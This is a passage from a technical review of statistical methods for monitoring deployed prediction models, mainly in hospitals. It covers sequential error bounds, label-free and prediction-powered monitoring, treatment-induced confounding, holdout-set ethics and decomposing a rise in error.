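Suppose the hospital knows that the original error rate was 10%, tolerates no rise, and sets α at 5%. The model's error rate in use is 15% from the first day. The alarm goes off once the square-root margin shrinks to 5 percentage points. At t = 4,000, α_t is about 0.0000000019 and the margin is 5.0 points, so the hospital needs about 4,000 labels, which takes eight weeks at 70 labelled cases a day. A clinic with seven labelled cases a week would need 11 years.

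| Method | Labels needed to detect a rise from 10% to 15% |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding bound, one check at a sample size fixed in advance | 600 |
| Hoeffding bound, valid at all times | 4,000 |
| Hoeffding bound, valid at all times, with a 2-point tolerance | 12,400 |
| Chernoff bound for yes/no errors, valid at all times | 1,500 |

Hoeffding's inequality allows for the greatest possible variation, which occurs at an error rate of 50%. Errors vary much less at a rate of 10% or 15%, and the Chernoff bound in the last row takes advantage of this. Podkopaev and Ramdas likewise found that bounds adapting to the observed variance detected harmful shifts with fewer labels.

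In practice, the hospital has only an estimate of the original error rate. With 1,000 test cases and δ_S at 2.5%, Hoeffding's inequality puts the upper bound 4.3 points above the observed rate, which leaves only 0.7 points of a 5-point rise to detect. In simulations with the same number of test cases, Podkopaev and Ramdas used sharper bounds to reduce this margin to about 2.5 points. A small test set can therefore limit monitoring for as long as the model is in use. The hospital can avoid the problem by comparing the error rate with a fixed limit, such as 20%, instead of the estimated original rate.

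Dolin and colleagues warn that average performance can hide a decline in a particular group of patients. If the error rate doubles from 10% to 20% in a group that makes up 5% of patients, the overall rate rises by only half a percentage point, and detecting that with the Hoeffding bound would take about 600,000 labels. A separate test for the group would take about 850 of its own labels, or 17,000 patients in total. But each additional group the hospital tests adds to the chance of a false alarm, so the hospital has to divide its 5% allowance for false alarms among the groups.

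### Missing and late labels

If labels are missing at random, the only effect is a smaller sample. But often they are not missing at random, for example when doctors order confirmatory tests mainly for flagged patients. If 10% of patients have no label and the error rate among the others is 10%, the overall rate could be anywhere between 9% and 19%. Collecting more labels in the same way would not narrow this range, but having clinicians review even a small random sample of records would. Even complete labels can give the wrong error rate if treatment has changed the outcomes, as the next section explains.

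Podkopaev and Ramdas designed the alarm rule to accept labels in delayed batches. Late labels do not invalidate the rule, but they do postpone detection. If a hospital updated its model daily and the model predicted events over 90 days, as the VA algorithm does, the latest error rate would describe a version about 90 updates old.

Some outcomes are also known sooner than others. The hospital can label a death in the first week at once, but it must wait the full 90 days to record that a patient survived them. If it used every label as soon as it arrived, the early data would consist almost entirely of deaths and admissions. A bank has the same problem, because it learns of defaults before the other loans have ended. Both should wait until they know the outcome of every case in a group.

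### A few true labels and many model-made ones

Prediction-powered monitoring reduces the number of true labels needed. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model to label the cases that nobody has checked, then corrects that model's mistakes with the few cases that have true labels.

Suppose a hospital has 1,500 unlabelled cases and 100 labelled ones. The deployed model's output differs from the second model's label on 12% of the unlabelled cases. On the labelled cases, it differs from the second model's label 11% of the time and from the true label 14% of the time. Using the second model's labels therefore seems to understate the error rate by 3 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 12% + 3% = 15%.

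The estimate is correct on average even if the second model is poor, because the labelled cases measure its bias. These cases must be drawn at random from the same stream as the unlabelled ones. If staff labelled only the easy cases, the correction would not apply to the difficult ones. Under random sampling, Zhang and colleagues can use the same alarm rule as before and get the same type of guarantee against false alarms.

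The benefit depends on how closely the model-made losses follow the true ones. A weight, η, controls how much the estimate relies on the second model:

estimate = η × (model-made loss on unlabelled cases) + (true loss − η × model-made loss, on labelled cases)

At η = 0 the second model has no influence, and at η = 1 the formula gives the calculation above. If the correlation between the true and model-made losses is 0.8 and there are 15 unlabelled cases for each labelled one, the best η reduces the variance of the estimate by 60%. With no correlation, the best η is 0. Zhang and colleagues estimate this weight from earlier data only, because choosing it with the current labels could bias the result.

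The combined method brought modest improvements in the experiments. At each time step, the monitor received one labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones. On photographs with gradually increasing noise, the average error passed the permitted limit at step 600. Monitoring with true labels alone raised an alarm at about step 800, and the combined method raised one at about step 760.

They also monitored a small language model that answered questions, and made the questions harder from step 200. The average error passed the limit at step 280, and the alarms came at about steps 530 and 500. Alarms came earlier when a better second model supplied the labels, on average at step 450 with GPT-4.1 and step 509 with a small Qwen model. In repeated runs where the error stayed within the limit, the share with a false alarm remained below the 15% target throughout.

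One reason for the modest gains may be that the corrected estimate for a single step can fall below 0 or rise above 1. The confidence sequence has to allow for this wider range, which makes its margins larger.

### Monitoring without labels

Without labels from the period of use, a monitor needs another sign that a prediction is likely to be wrong. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024), Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues at the bank J.P. Morgan train a second model to estimate the deployed model's error from the inputs. They use labelled data from before deployment to choose a threshold, and flag every new case whose estimated error is above it.

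The share of cases with a high error is

(share flagged) − (share wrongly flagged) + (share missed)

Only the first term, the share of cases the monitor flags, is observable without labels. Amoukou and colleagues leave out the missed cases, since including them could only raise the total, and assume that the share of wrongly flagged cases is no higher in use than in the original data. Suppose the monitor originally flagged 10% of cases, including 3% that it flagged wrongly. If it now flags 30%, then under this assumption at least 27% of cases have a high error. The alarm goes off when this lower bound, minus a margin for chance, exceeds the original level by more than the tolerance.

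The assumption can fail if patients become more unusual without becoming harder to predict. The monitor might then wrongly flag 23% of cases instead of 3%. Like input and output checks, the method also misses pure concept drift, because its estimated errors depend only on the inputs.

The error estimator only has to rank the cases roughly by error, so its estimates need not be accurate. In one set of experiments, Amoukou and colleagues created thousands of shifts in data on house prices, bicycle rentals, home-equity credit and health. Their estimators explained only 10% to 26% of the variation in the errors, but the method still detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Podkopaev and Ramdas's rule, applied to the average estimated error, detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false.

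The results were weaker on natural shifts. Amoukou and colleagues took models trained on 2014 US census data from one state to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, and applied them to other states and to years up to 2018. The method detected only 48% of the harmful shifts, although fewer than 2% of its alarms were false. On average, alarms came about 430 cases after the shift began. Some of the missed shifts may have been unimportant, because the researchers counted any increase in error, however small, as harmful.

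### When the model changes at every step

Test-time adaptation adds a difficulty, because each batch of data meets a different version of the model. Schirmer and colleagues take the error of each version on the batch it actually handled and average these errors over time. They compare this average with the error of the original, unadapted model on the original data:

(1/t) Σ R_k(p_k) ≤ R₀(p₀) + ε_tol

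Here p₀ is the original model, p_k is the version in use at step k, and R_k is the risk on the data at that step. An alarm means that the adapting system is now less accurate, by more than the tolerance, than the original model was at approval. The hospital cannot tell from the alarm whether adaptation caused the decline, because the original model might have done even worse on the new data. Finding out would require running both models.

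Schirmer and colleagues use the model's own uncertainty instead of training an error estimator. They define uncertainty as 1 minus the probability the model gives to its top answer, and they flag a prediction when its uncertainty exceeds a threshold. The probabilities do not have to be calibrated, but wrong predictions must tend to be more uncertain than correct ones.

Their assumption is also weaker than the one Amoukou and colleagues make, because it allows the share of wrongly flagged cases to rise as long as missed errors offset the increase. Suppose again that the monitor flags 30% of cases and that it originally flagged 3% of all cases wrongly, so the lower bound on the error rate is 30 − 3 = 27%. If the monitor now wrongly flags 6% and misses errors in 4%, the true error rate is 30 − 6 + 4 = 28%, so the bound still holds.

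A fixed threshold would not work for long. Tent, for example, makes the model more confident with each update, so fewer predictions would exceed the threshold even if they were wrong. Schirmer and colleagues therefore run every new version on the same 1,000 labelled cases from the original data, and reset the threshold to the level that best separates that version's errors from its correct answers. Using only 100 cases delayed detection slightly at most. A hospital would have to keep these cases available wherever it uses the model.

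They tested the monitor with Tent and three other adaptation methods, a tolerance of 5 percentage points and a permitted false-alarm rate of 20%.

| Data | True average error | Monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs, unaltered | Within the limit | Silent |
| The same photographs with heavy noise | Over the limit immediately | Alarm within 25 steps |
| School yearbook portraits from later years | Over the limit | Alarm |
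| Satellite images from later years | Rising, but within the limit | Silent |

The monitor also detected collapse, in which an adapting model gives every case the same answer. Schirmer and colleagues caused a collapse by setting Tent's learning rate very high, and the monitor raised an alarm soon afterwards. A collapsed model can be very confident, but the monitor probably still detects it because the model also gets nearly all the labelled cases wrong, so the best threshold is one that flags almost everything.

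The monitor failed on methods that adapt only the model's last layer. These methods rescale that layer so that the model's uncertainty is similar for all cases. Uncertainty then no longer separates errors from correct answers, and the monitor missed severe shifts. It worked better when it used the distance between a case and the nearest typical example of a class instead of uncertainty. A hospital would therefore have to retest the monitor whenever it changed the adaptation method.

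The assumption also failed throughout the heavy-noise test when the model did not adapt, because the threshold then never changed. This may partly explain why the same monitor failed to raise any alarm in Zhang and colleagues' photograph experiment, where the monitored model was fixed.

Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that checking their assumption requires labels from the period of use, which the hospital lacks. Label-free monitoring is therefore better as an early warning between periodic checks on a random sample of labelled cases than as a replacement for those checks.

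### When a good average hides a recent decline

All the alarms described so far use the average error since monitoring began, which responds slowly after a long good period. Suppose the error rate is 10% for the first 10,000 cases and then rises to 15%. Detecting the rise with the Hoeffding bound takes about 9,500 more labels, compared with 4,000 if the rate had been 15% from the start. With a 2-point tolerance, the average does not reach the 12% limit until about 6,700 cases after the rise, so the alarm stays off until then even though the current model is wrong for 15% of patients.

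The problem is worse for a model that keeps changing, because the average error rate includes versions no longer in use. If 99 versions have an error rate of 10% and the 100th has an error rate of 90%, the average over equal-sized batches is only 10.8%.

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, test the current risk instead. Their null hypothesis is that the expected loss has stayed at or below a limit ε at every step. The method works like a series of bets against that hypothesis. The monitor starts with a wealth of 1, and after t cases it has

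M_t = (1 + λ₁(z₁ − ε)) × … × (1 + λ_t(z_t − ε))

where z is the loss on each case and λ is the size of the bet, which the monitor sets before it sees the outcome. If the hypothesis is true, the wealth is not expected to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. The proof allows any kind of shift and does not require the cases to be independent.

With a limit of 10% and λ = 5/9, each error multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and each correct prediction multiplies it by 0.944. For a false-alarm rate of 5%, the alarm goes off when the wealth reaches 20. If the error rate is 15% from the start, reaching that level takes about 250 labels on average. This number is low partly because the bet is the best one for an error rate of exactly 15%, which people running a real monitor would not know in advance.

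A period of low error can delay this alarm too. After 1,000 cases with an error rate of 10%, the monitor's wealth is typically about 0.00002, and it needs almost 900 labels at the higher error rate to get back to 1. Timans and colleagues reduce the delay by betting nothing while the observed error rate is below the limit and using only the most recent cases.

The tests compared the method with a simple alarm that goes off when the observed error rate exceeds 10%, with no allowance for chance. Each test covered about 100 possible decision thresholds, and the permitted false-alarm rate was 10%. The table gives the average delay, in steps, after the true error passed the limit. Its last column gives the share of thresholds at which the simple alarm exceeded the permitted false-alarm rate.

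| Task | Betting, full history | Betting, last 50 cases | Simple alarm, last 50 cases | Thresholds with too many false alarms, simple alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting unfamiliar images | 563 | 349 | 77 | 71% |
| Classifying satellite images | 262 | 239 | 101 | 6% |
| Predicting wear in ship turbines | 1,416 | 394 | 146 | 9% |

The betting method raised no false alarms in any of these tests, with 50 runs per task. The shorter history helped most with the turbines, which deteriorate slowly after a long healthy period. Timans and colleagues warn that a shorter history also makes false alarms more likely. A hospital could therefore still see some over several years.

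Another approach is to start a new test with every label, so that some test always begins close to the moment of change, but this makes the false-alarm guarantee much weaker. Podkopaev and Ramdas cite a classic result that if each test has a false-alarm probability of δ, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ. A δ of 5% therefore guarantees an average of only 20 labels before a false alarm, and guaranteeing 10,000 requires a δ of 0.01%. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) takes a related approach and shows that the expected delay in detecting a harmful shift is inversely related to the increase in loss, so large failures are detected quickly but small ones can continue for a long time.

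Whether the average or the current error matters more depends on the use. Zhang and colleagues track the average because they want to detect lasting declines and retraining is expensive. If a model does slightly worse every winter, its current error would exceed a set limit each year, but its average error might never exceed it. On a hospital ward, where a sudden failure could harm patients within days, the current error seems the better choice.

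A hospital can also restart the average at fixed intervals or with each new version of the model. If it starts a new test every quarter and gives each one a quarter of its yearly 5%, the number of labels the Hoeffding bound requires to detect a rate of 15% rises only slightly, from 4,000 to about 4,300. A hospital with 70 labelled cases a day would collect enough within the quarter. The clinic with seven a week would collect about 90, so it would have to pool its data with other clinics or settle for detecting only very large failures.

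## Measuring a model whose predictions change outcomes

Even with complete and accurate labels, a hospital can misjudge a model if staff have changed the outcomes by acting on its predictions.

### When a useful model looks inaccurate

Suppose a model flags 1,000 hospital patients as having a 40% risk of deterioration. The prediction is correct because 400 of them would deteriorate without treatment. Staff treat all 1,000, which prevents half of the deteriorations. The hospital then records 200 deteriorations, a rate of 20%, and its monitoring system incorrectly reports that the model predicts twice the true risk.

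Other measures fall too. The table assumes that 2% of the 9,000 unflagged patients deteriorate.

| Measure | If nobody had been treated | As recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Positive predictive value | 40% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 69% | 53% |
| Specificity | 94% | 92% |
| AUROC of the alert | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Share of unflagged patients who stay well | 98% | 98% |

The last row does not change because the alerts did not affect the care of unflagged patients.

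This problem is known as confounding by intervention. Each patient has two potential outcomes, Y(0) without the treatment and Y(1) with it, and the hospital only ever sees one of them. The model predicts Y(0), but the records of treated patients contain Y(1). For the flagged group,

recorded rate = untreated risk × (1 − share of events prevented)

Suppose a model predicts a 40% risk for a group of patients, its alerts prompt treatment, and 20% of the patients have the event. The model may be accurate, with the treatment preventing half the events. Alternatively, the untreated risk may have been 20%, in which case the model overestimated it and the treatment did nothing. The recorded rate is the same in both cases, so staff cannot tell from that rate alone whether the alerts help patients. If the hospital in the first case ran out of the treatment, the rate would rise to 40%, and the model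 would seem to have improved while patients did worse.

Vanderbilt University Medical Center may have had this problem with LACE+, a model that predicts readmission within 30 days. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, found signs that actual readmissions were falling relative to predicted ones in the last year of their data. They point out that the hospital might have become better at preventing readmissions, or the model's calibration might have worsened. Their data also missed readmissions to other hospitals, which could produce the same trend if they became more common.

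The distortion can be large. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* simulates a model whose alerts raised the share of patients receiving a preventive treatment by 16 percentage points. Measured sensitivity was then off by about 40% of its true value, and measured positive predictive value by about 65%, although the model had not changed.

### When a harmful model looks accurate

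A model can also harm patients while its measured accuracy improves. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that gives palliative radiotherapy to all patients with end-stage cancer. To reduce overtreatment, the centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate and stops giving radiotherapy to patients with a poor prediction. Those patients have fast-growing tumours, which respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones, so the centre withdraws the treatment from the patients who benefit most.

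Suppose 60 of 100 patients with slow-growing tumours survive six months, with or without radiotherapy. Of 100 patients with fast-growing tumours, 40 survive with radiotherapy and 20 without it. The new policy, which withholds radiotherapy from patients with fast-growing tumours, leads to 20 more deaths within six months. It also widens the survival gap between the groups from 20 percentage points to 40, which raises the model's AUROC from 0.60 to 0.71.

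The formal result covers a setting with two groups of patients, a binary treatment and a binary outcome. Before the model was deployed, doctors treated everyone or no one. Now they treat only the group whose predicted probability is above a threshold, and the mix of patients stays the same. Since only one group's treatment changes, any change in AUROC comes from that group's outcomes. How to interpret the change depends on what the model predicts and whether doctors previously treated everyone or no one.

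| Outcome predicted, and who gets treatment | Earlier policy | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good outcome, treat those likely to do well | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Good outcome, treat those likely to do well | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Bad outcome, treat those at high risk | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Bad outcome, treat those at high risk | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

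The radiotherapy example belongs in the first row and the example of the 1,000 flagged patients in the last. Among those patients, the AUROC fell from 0.81 to 0.72 because treatment brought the high-risk group's outcomes closer to everyone else's. A hospital that withdrew the model because of that fall would lose the benefit.

van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a treatment harms neither group and doctors reserve it for patients with a good predicted outcome, the AUROC cannot fall. This is true however accurate the model was beforehand, so a good validation result offers no protection. In their numerical experiments, harmful policies arose with ordinary treatment effects, and some raised the AUROC by more than 0.1.

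Hospitals seldom meet these conditions. Doctors usually treat some patients and not others, and other aspects of care change at the same time. The researchers recommend the table only for judging afterwards whether a model that a hospital introduced without proper testing did harm.

In the radiotherapy example, a calibration check would reveal a change, since the model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survive. But a similar discrepancy appears among the flagged patients, whom the model is helping. The same article proves that a model can stay calibrated after deployment only if it changes nobody's treatment, or changes it only where treatment makes no difference. A hospital should therefore expect some miscalibration from a model that improves care. Retraining would restore calibration in both examples and remove the warning.

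### Untreated patients and weighting

To judge the predictions themselves, a hospital has to estimate what would have happened without treatment. The simplest way is to count only untreated patients, whose outcomes are unaltered, but staff do not choose these patients at random.

Suppose the 1,000 flagged patients include 500 severe cases, of whom 60% would deteriorate without treatment, and 500 milder cases, of whom 20% would. Staff treat 90% of the severe cases and half of the milder ones. Among the untreated patients, 30 of the 50 severe cases and 50 of the 250 milder cases deteriorate. That is 80 out of 300, or 27%, whereas 40% of all the flagged patients would have deteriorated if none had been treated.

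Inverse propensity weighting corrects for this. A severe case had a 10% chance of going untreated, so each untreated severe case counts as ten patients. Each untreated milder case counts as two. The weighted number of deteriorations is 30 × 10 + 50 × 2 = 400 out of 1,000, which is the correct 40%.

The method depends on two conditions. The first, conditional exchangeability, means that among patients with the same recorded characteristics, the decision to treat is unrelated to what would happen without treatment. It fails if doctors respond to something that is not in the records, such as how ill a patient looks. The hospital cannot test for this from those records alone.

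The second condition, positivity, means that every kind of patient has some chance of going untreated. If staff treated 99% of the severe cases, only five would remain untreated, and each would count as 100 patients. One more deterioration among those five would then raise the estimate by 10 percentage points. If staff treated every severe case, there would be no untreated severe cases to weight. Better models make this problem more likely because staff follow them more closely.

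Positivity can fail in the other direction when a model leads doctors to withhold treatment. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, imagine a rule that denies ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to anyone with a predicted survival below 10%. The model predicts 9% survival for stem-cell transplant patients with severe lung failure, so none of them gets ECMO. If ECMO later improved enough to save some of these patients, the hospital's records would not show the improvement.

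The weights also have to stay up to date. If staff came to trust the model more and treated 95% of severe cases instead of 90%, a hospital using the old weights would count the severe group at half its true size.

### Checking each level of predicted risk

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, avoid weights by monitoring conditional performance, or performance among patients with the same prediction. If the model predicts 60% for the severe cases and 20% for the milder ones, the hospital compares each prediction with the outcome rate among the untreated patients who received it. The outcome occurred in 30 of 50 untreated severe cases (60%) and 50 of 250 untreated milder ones (20%), so the model is well calibrated. If staff treated more of the severe cases, the result would be the same but less certain, because there would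 be fewer untreated patients.

This works under either of two conditions, called ignorability conditions because they let the monitor ignore how staff chose whom to treat. One is conditional exchangeability, now among patients with the same prediction. The other is time-constant selection bias, which allows doctors to use unrecorded information as long as its effect stays the same over time.

For example, doctors may notice signs of recovery that are missing from the record, so the severe cases they leave untreated have a risk of 50%, compared with 60% for all severe cases. If the overall risk rises to 70% and the gap stays at 10 points, the risk among untreated patients rises to 60%. The monitor detects this 10-point increase, but it does not show whether the original predictions were accurate. If doctors relied more on those signs as the risk rose, the rate among untreated patients might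 stay at 50%, and the monitor would miss the change.

The researchers combined this approach with a CUSUM chart and tested it in simulations. With enough initial data, the false-alarm rate stayed close to its 10% target under either condition. They then varied how closely clinicians followed the model. At the highest level of trust, nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% was treated. This greatly delayed alarms when the patients at highest risk had changed most, because few of them went untreated. When the change was equally large among low-risk patients, trust had little effect on the delay.

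They also broke the second condition by making clinicians rely more on an unrecorded risk factor. In the worst case, this coincided with the change in risk, and the monitor's power to detect that change fell by 30%. Retraining the model also delayed alarms. The median delay grew by 80 patients after a large change. After a small change, fewer than half of the runs raised an alarm, often because retraining had corrected the model first.

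Feng and colleagues then replayed the records of 2,434 surgical patients in San Francisco, using a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. They counted patients as treated if they received at least two anti-nausea drugs. Monitoring of the locked model started in December 2019 and raised an alarm in late 2020, and the chart suggested that the change had begun in May. Over this period, the hospital had changed its use of anti-nausea drugs and the pandemic had changed which patients had surgery. The change in drug use complicates the method because it may also have changed which patients went untreated. Monitoring of a retrained version raised no alarm, but its baseline included the first months of the pandemic, which may have made the change harder to detect.

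### Choosing what to monitor

A hospital also has to decide which kind of failure should set off an alarm. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, simulated a readmission model whose predictions influence whether a patient gets a follow-up appointment within five days. They compared three criteria:

- the average positive and negative predictive values
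- the same values within chosen subgroups
- whether the predicted risks are too extreme in any subgroup

Unlike the first two criteria, the third doesn't need inverse weights, because the model predicts a separate risk with and without follow-up, and the monitor checks whichever prediction matches the care the patient received. It therefore avoids the positivity condition. However, the result is harder to interpret, and a small subgroup that was poorly calibrated from the start can trigger an alarm.

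The researchers tested each criterion with observational data, in which clinicians chose the care, and with data in which care was partly randomized. They ran the resulting six procedures in 12 scenarios, alongside a simple monitor that ignored the effect of treatment. The simple monitor detected changes fastest when risk changed for everyone, partly because the model's own influence had already lowered the measured positive predictive value. In other scenarios it was among the slowest. Of the methods that accounted for treatment, those using the third criterion consistently detected changes best.

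Randomising care sped up detection only when risk had changed among patients who got follow-up. When the change affected patients without follow-up, randomising slowed detection because it moved some of them into the follow-up group, leaving fewer patients without follow-up to observe. The third criterion performed about equally well with randomised and observational data, so Feng and colleagues consider observational data a reasonable choice for it. Using observational data still requires conditional exchangeability, and the simulation doesn't show that a real hospital would meet this condition, because it was built to meet it.

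### Recording which alerts staff acted on

Recording how staff respond to a model's alerts helps explain a fall in its measured accuracy. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest that if clinicians usually follow the model's recommendations and it then appears less accurate, successful treatment may be the cause. If clinicians mostly ignore the alerts, treatment is a less likely explanation.

Such records are hard to make. A surgeon may be unable to say how far a risk score influenced a decision to operate, as Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) point out in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*. Most UK healthcare settings also lack the digital systems to record that influence. Even a perfect record would not show what would have happened to the treated patients without treatment.

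*Post-Market Surveillance* fills that gap with a separate estimate of how well the treatment works. Its correction is

true positive predictive value = recorded value − CE/(share of patients flagged)

where CE is the model's effect on the overall rate of deterioration. Among the 10,000 patients, the model prevented 200 deteriorations, so CE is −2 percentage points. The corrected value is 20% + 2%/10% = 40%.

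To find CE, the hospital multiplies the average effect of the treatment on treated patients by the share of patients treated, then subtracts the pre-deployment value of that product. Here the treatment lowers risk by 20 percentage points, and the share treated rose from zero to 10%, which gives −2 points. The correction is only as accurate as this estimate. If the treatment actually lowered risk by 10 points, the true value would be 30%, but the hospital would still calculate 40%.

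In simulations, the corrected figures closely followed the true ones. But the method handles only yes-or-no outcomes and one prediction per patient or hospital stay, and it assumes that the model influences care only through its alerts. It therefore doesn't fit a ward model that recalculates scores all day, or a setting where nurses can see the scores of unflagged patients.

### Silent running before use

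Before switching on the alerts, a hospital can run the model on live data without showing anyone the predictions. The outcomes then reflect ordinary care, so the hospital doesn't need to correct for the model's influence.

Silent running also exposes technical problems. In *DEPLOYR*, Corbin, Maclay and colleagues (2023) describe software that connects models to live patient records at Stanford. For five weeks in early 2023, they silently ran 12 models that predict whether a laboratory test result will be abnormal. All 12 had a lower AUROC than in tests on past records, by 0.01 to 0.08. Possible reasons include changes in the data since training, and information in the historical database that is not available when the model makes its prediction.

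These models are meant to discourage unnecessary tests. Once they are in use, doctors would stop ordering tests for the most predictable cases, so those cases would no longer have labels. A silent trial takes place before those labels are lost, but it cannot measure how doctors will respond to the alerts, and its results become outdated as patients and care change. If the hospital later runs a new version silently while the old one is still sending alerts, the outcomes will already reflect the old version's influence.

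### Randomised and staggered alerts

After launch, a hospital can keep an unbiased comparison by withholding some alerts at random. Suppose it withholds the alerts for 100 of the 1,000 flagged patients, and about 40 of them deteriorate, compared with about 180 (20%) of the other 900. The 40% rate without alerts matches the predicted risk, with a margin of error of about 10 points, and the 20-point difference between the groups is the benefit of the alerts. If the true risk were 20% and the alerts did nothing, about 20% of each group would deteriorate.

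Patients who got an alert but no treatment cannot replace this group, because staff may have had good reasons not to treat them, as the severe and milder cases showed. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) rejects such a "natural" holdout set even where the hospital records every treatment.

Accuracy on past data cannot replace the comparison either. Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu (2020), in *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction*, explain that the number of true positives is only an upper limit on how many events alerts could prevent. Two models with the same sensitivity can prevent different numbers of events if one identifies more patients who are too ill to benefit from treatment. They also warn that treatment prompted by a first alert affects all the patient's later readings and alerts. On a ward that scores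 patients repeatedly, randomising whole hospital stays would therefore be simpler than randomising individual alerts.

Randomising individual patients has a practical weakness, because nurses who learn from alerts about some patients may watch the others more closely. A cluster-randomised trial avoids much of this problem by giving the model to some wards or hospitals and not to others. Van Amsterdam and colleagues regard such a trial as the best test of whether a model is safe to use. It needs enough clusters for the differences between them to balance out, and Balcarcel and colleagues note that it can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

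In a staggered rollout, or stepped-wedge trial, sites start using the model in random order until all of them have it. Chislett and colleagues cite a trial that used this design to introduce a model for predicting emergency admissions in Welsh primary care. Analysts have to separate the model's effect from changes over time, and the comparison ends when the last site starts using the model.

A regression discontinuity study estimates the benefit of alerts by comparing patients just above the alert threshold with patients just below it, so it withholds no alerts beyond those the threshold already rules out. With a threshold of 25%, patients with predicted risks of 24% and 26% are almost alike, but only the second group triggers an alert. Corbin and colleagues suggest this design for models that show nothing below the threshold. The estimate applies only to patients near the threshold, so the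 study might miss a large effect among the most severely ill.

### The ethics of withholding alerts

In the example, hiding 100 alerts leads to about 20 deteriorations that treatment would have prevented. *Post-Market Surveillance* objects that once an alert system is part of standard care, withholding its output may put patients at risk. Chislett and colleagues add that random withholding lacks the usual justification for a trial, which is genuine uncertainty about which option is better. If the alerts work, withholding them does harm, and if they don't, there is no reason to use the model.

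Asking for consent does not solve the problem. Volunteers may differ from other patients, which would bias the comparison, and seriously ill hospital patients may be unable to decide.

The case for withholding scores from some patients is that the alternatives can harm patients too. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* argues that without a holdout set, updates would eventually worsen risk scores for the whole population. A hospital might also act on misleading figures. If it switched off the model in the example because the risks seemed too high, 200 more patients would deteriorate for every 1,000 the model would have flagged.

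Often nobody knows whether the alerts work, although the argument about uncertainty also assumes that somebody does. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* finds that only a handful of cluster-randomised or stepped-wedge trials exist, and that many AI early-warning systems do not affect mortality. Before-and-after studies are more common, but their results can reflect other changes in care rather than the model. Chislett and colleagues accept that there may be real uncertainty when a hospital first introduces a model, so a randomised comparison is easiest to justify then.

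The objection is also weaker when a model leads doctors to withhold treatment. In the radiotherapy example, patients in the comparison group would keep the treatment they had before, which would help those with fast-growing tumours live longer. The hospital would discover the harm by comparing survival between the two groups, but would have missed it by relying on the rising AUROC.

When a model triggers treatment, whether a holdout set is acceptable depends largely on how quickly a missed alert can cause harm. Chislett and colleagues think one could be acceptable for SPARRA, which estimates the risk of emergency admission over the next year for people in Scotland. Family doctors weigh its monthly scores alongside much other information, and withholding a score is unlikely to cause immediate or serious harm. Epic's sepsis model updates its predictions every 15 minutes for patients who may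 need life-saving treatment at once, and Chislett and colleagues consider a holdout set for it a gross violation of research ethics. A hospital could still stagger the launch of a sepsis model whose benefit is unproven, since no ward would lose alerts it already had. Once there was good evidence that the alerts saved lives, the hospital would have to use methods that leave the alerts on and accept the assumptions those methods require.

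## Explaining what changed

When a hospital learns that its model's error rate has risen, it must find out why before it can choose a remedy. Several methods estimate how much each possible cause contributed to the rise, but all rely on assumptions that the data alone cannot confirm.

### Dividing a rise in error between two causes

Suppose half of a hospital's patients are younger and half are older, and its model is wrong for 5% of the younger patients and 15% of the older ones. The overall error rate is 10%. A year later, 30% of the patients are younger and 70% are older, and the error rate among older patients has risen to 20%. The overall rate is now 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 20% = 15.5%.

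The new mix of patients and the higher error rate among older patients have together added 5.5 percentage points to the overall error rate. An analyst can divide this rise by changing one factor at a time. If the mix changes first, the overall rate rises to 12%, so the mix adds 2 points and the higher error rate among older patients adds the other 3.5. If the error rate among older patients changes first, the overall rate rises to 12.5%, so that change adds 2.5 points and the mix adds 3.

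| Method | Points due to the mix | Points due to the higher error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Change the mix first | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Change the error rate first | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Shapley average | 2.5 | 3.0 |

The results differ because one percentage point of the rise occurs only when both factors change. The share of older patients has grown by 20 percentage points, and the error rate for those extra patients is 5 points higher than before. That point counts toward whichever factor the analyst changes last. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it, averages each factor's contribution over all possible orders. With ten factors, an exact calculation needs the error rate for 1,024 combinations of old and new conditions, so analysts usually approximate the value.

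The best method depends on the purpose. Restoring the old error rate among older patients would gain the hospital 3.5 points, because the repair would apply to today's mix of patients. The Shapley value of 3 points divides the past rise evenly but does not predict the result of this repair.

*A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (Wang, 2026) proposes a fixed order of steps for responding to a fall in a credit model's KS statistic. This statistic is the largest gap between the cumulative score distributions of borrowers who default and borrowers who repay, so a fall means that the model separates the two groups less well. The bank first resamples its data to get a 95% confidence interval for the fall, and investigates only if the whole interval is beyond its limit. With a limit of 10%, an interval of 7% to 18% would lead only to more frequent monitoring, while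 one of 12% to 18% would start an investigation.

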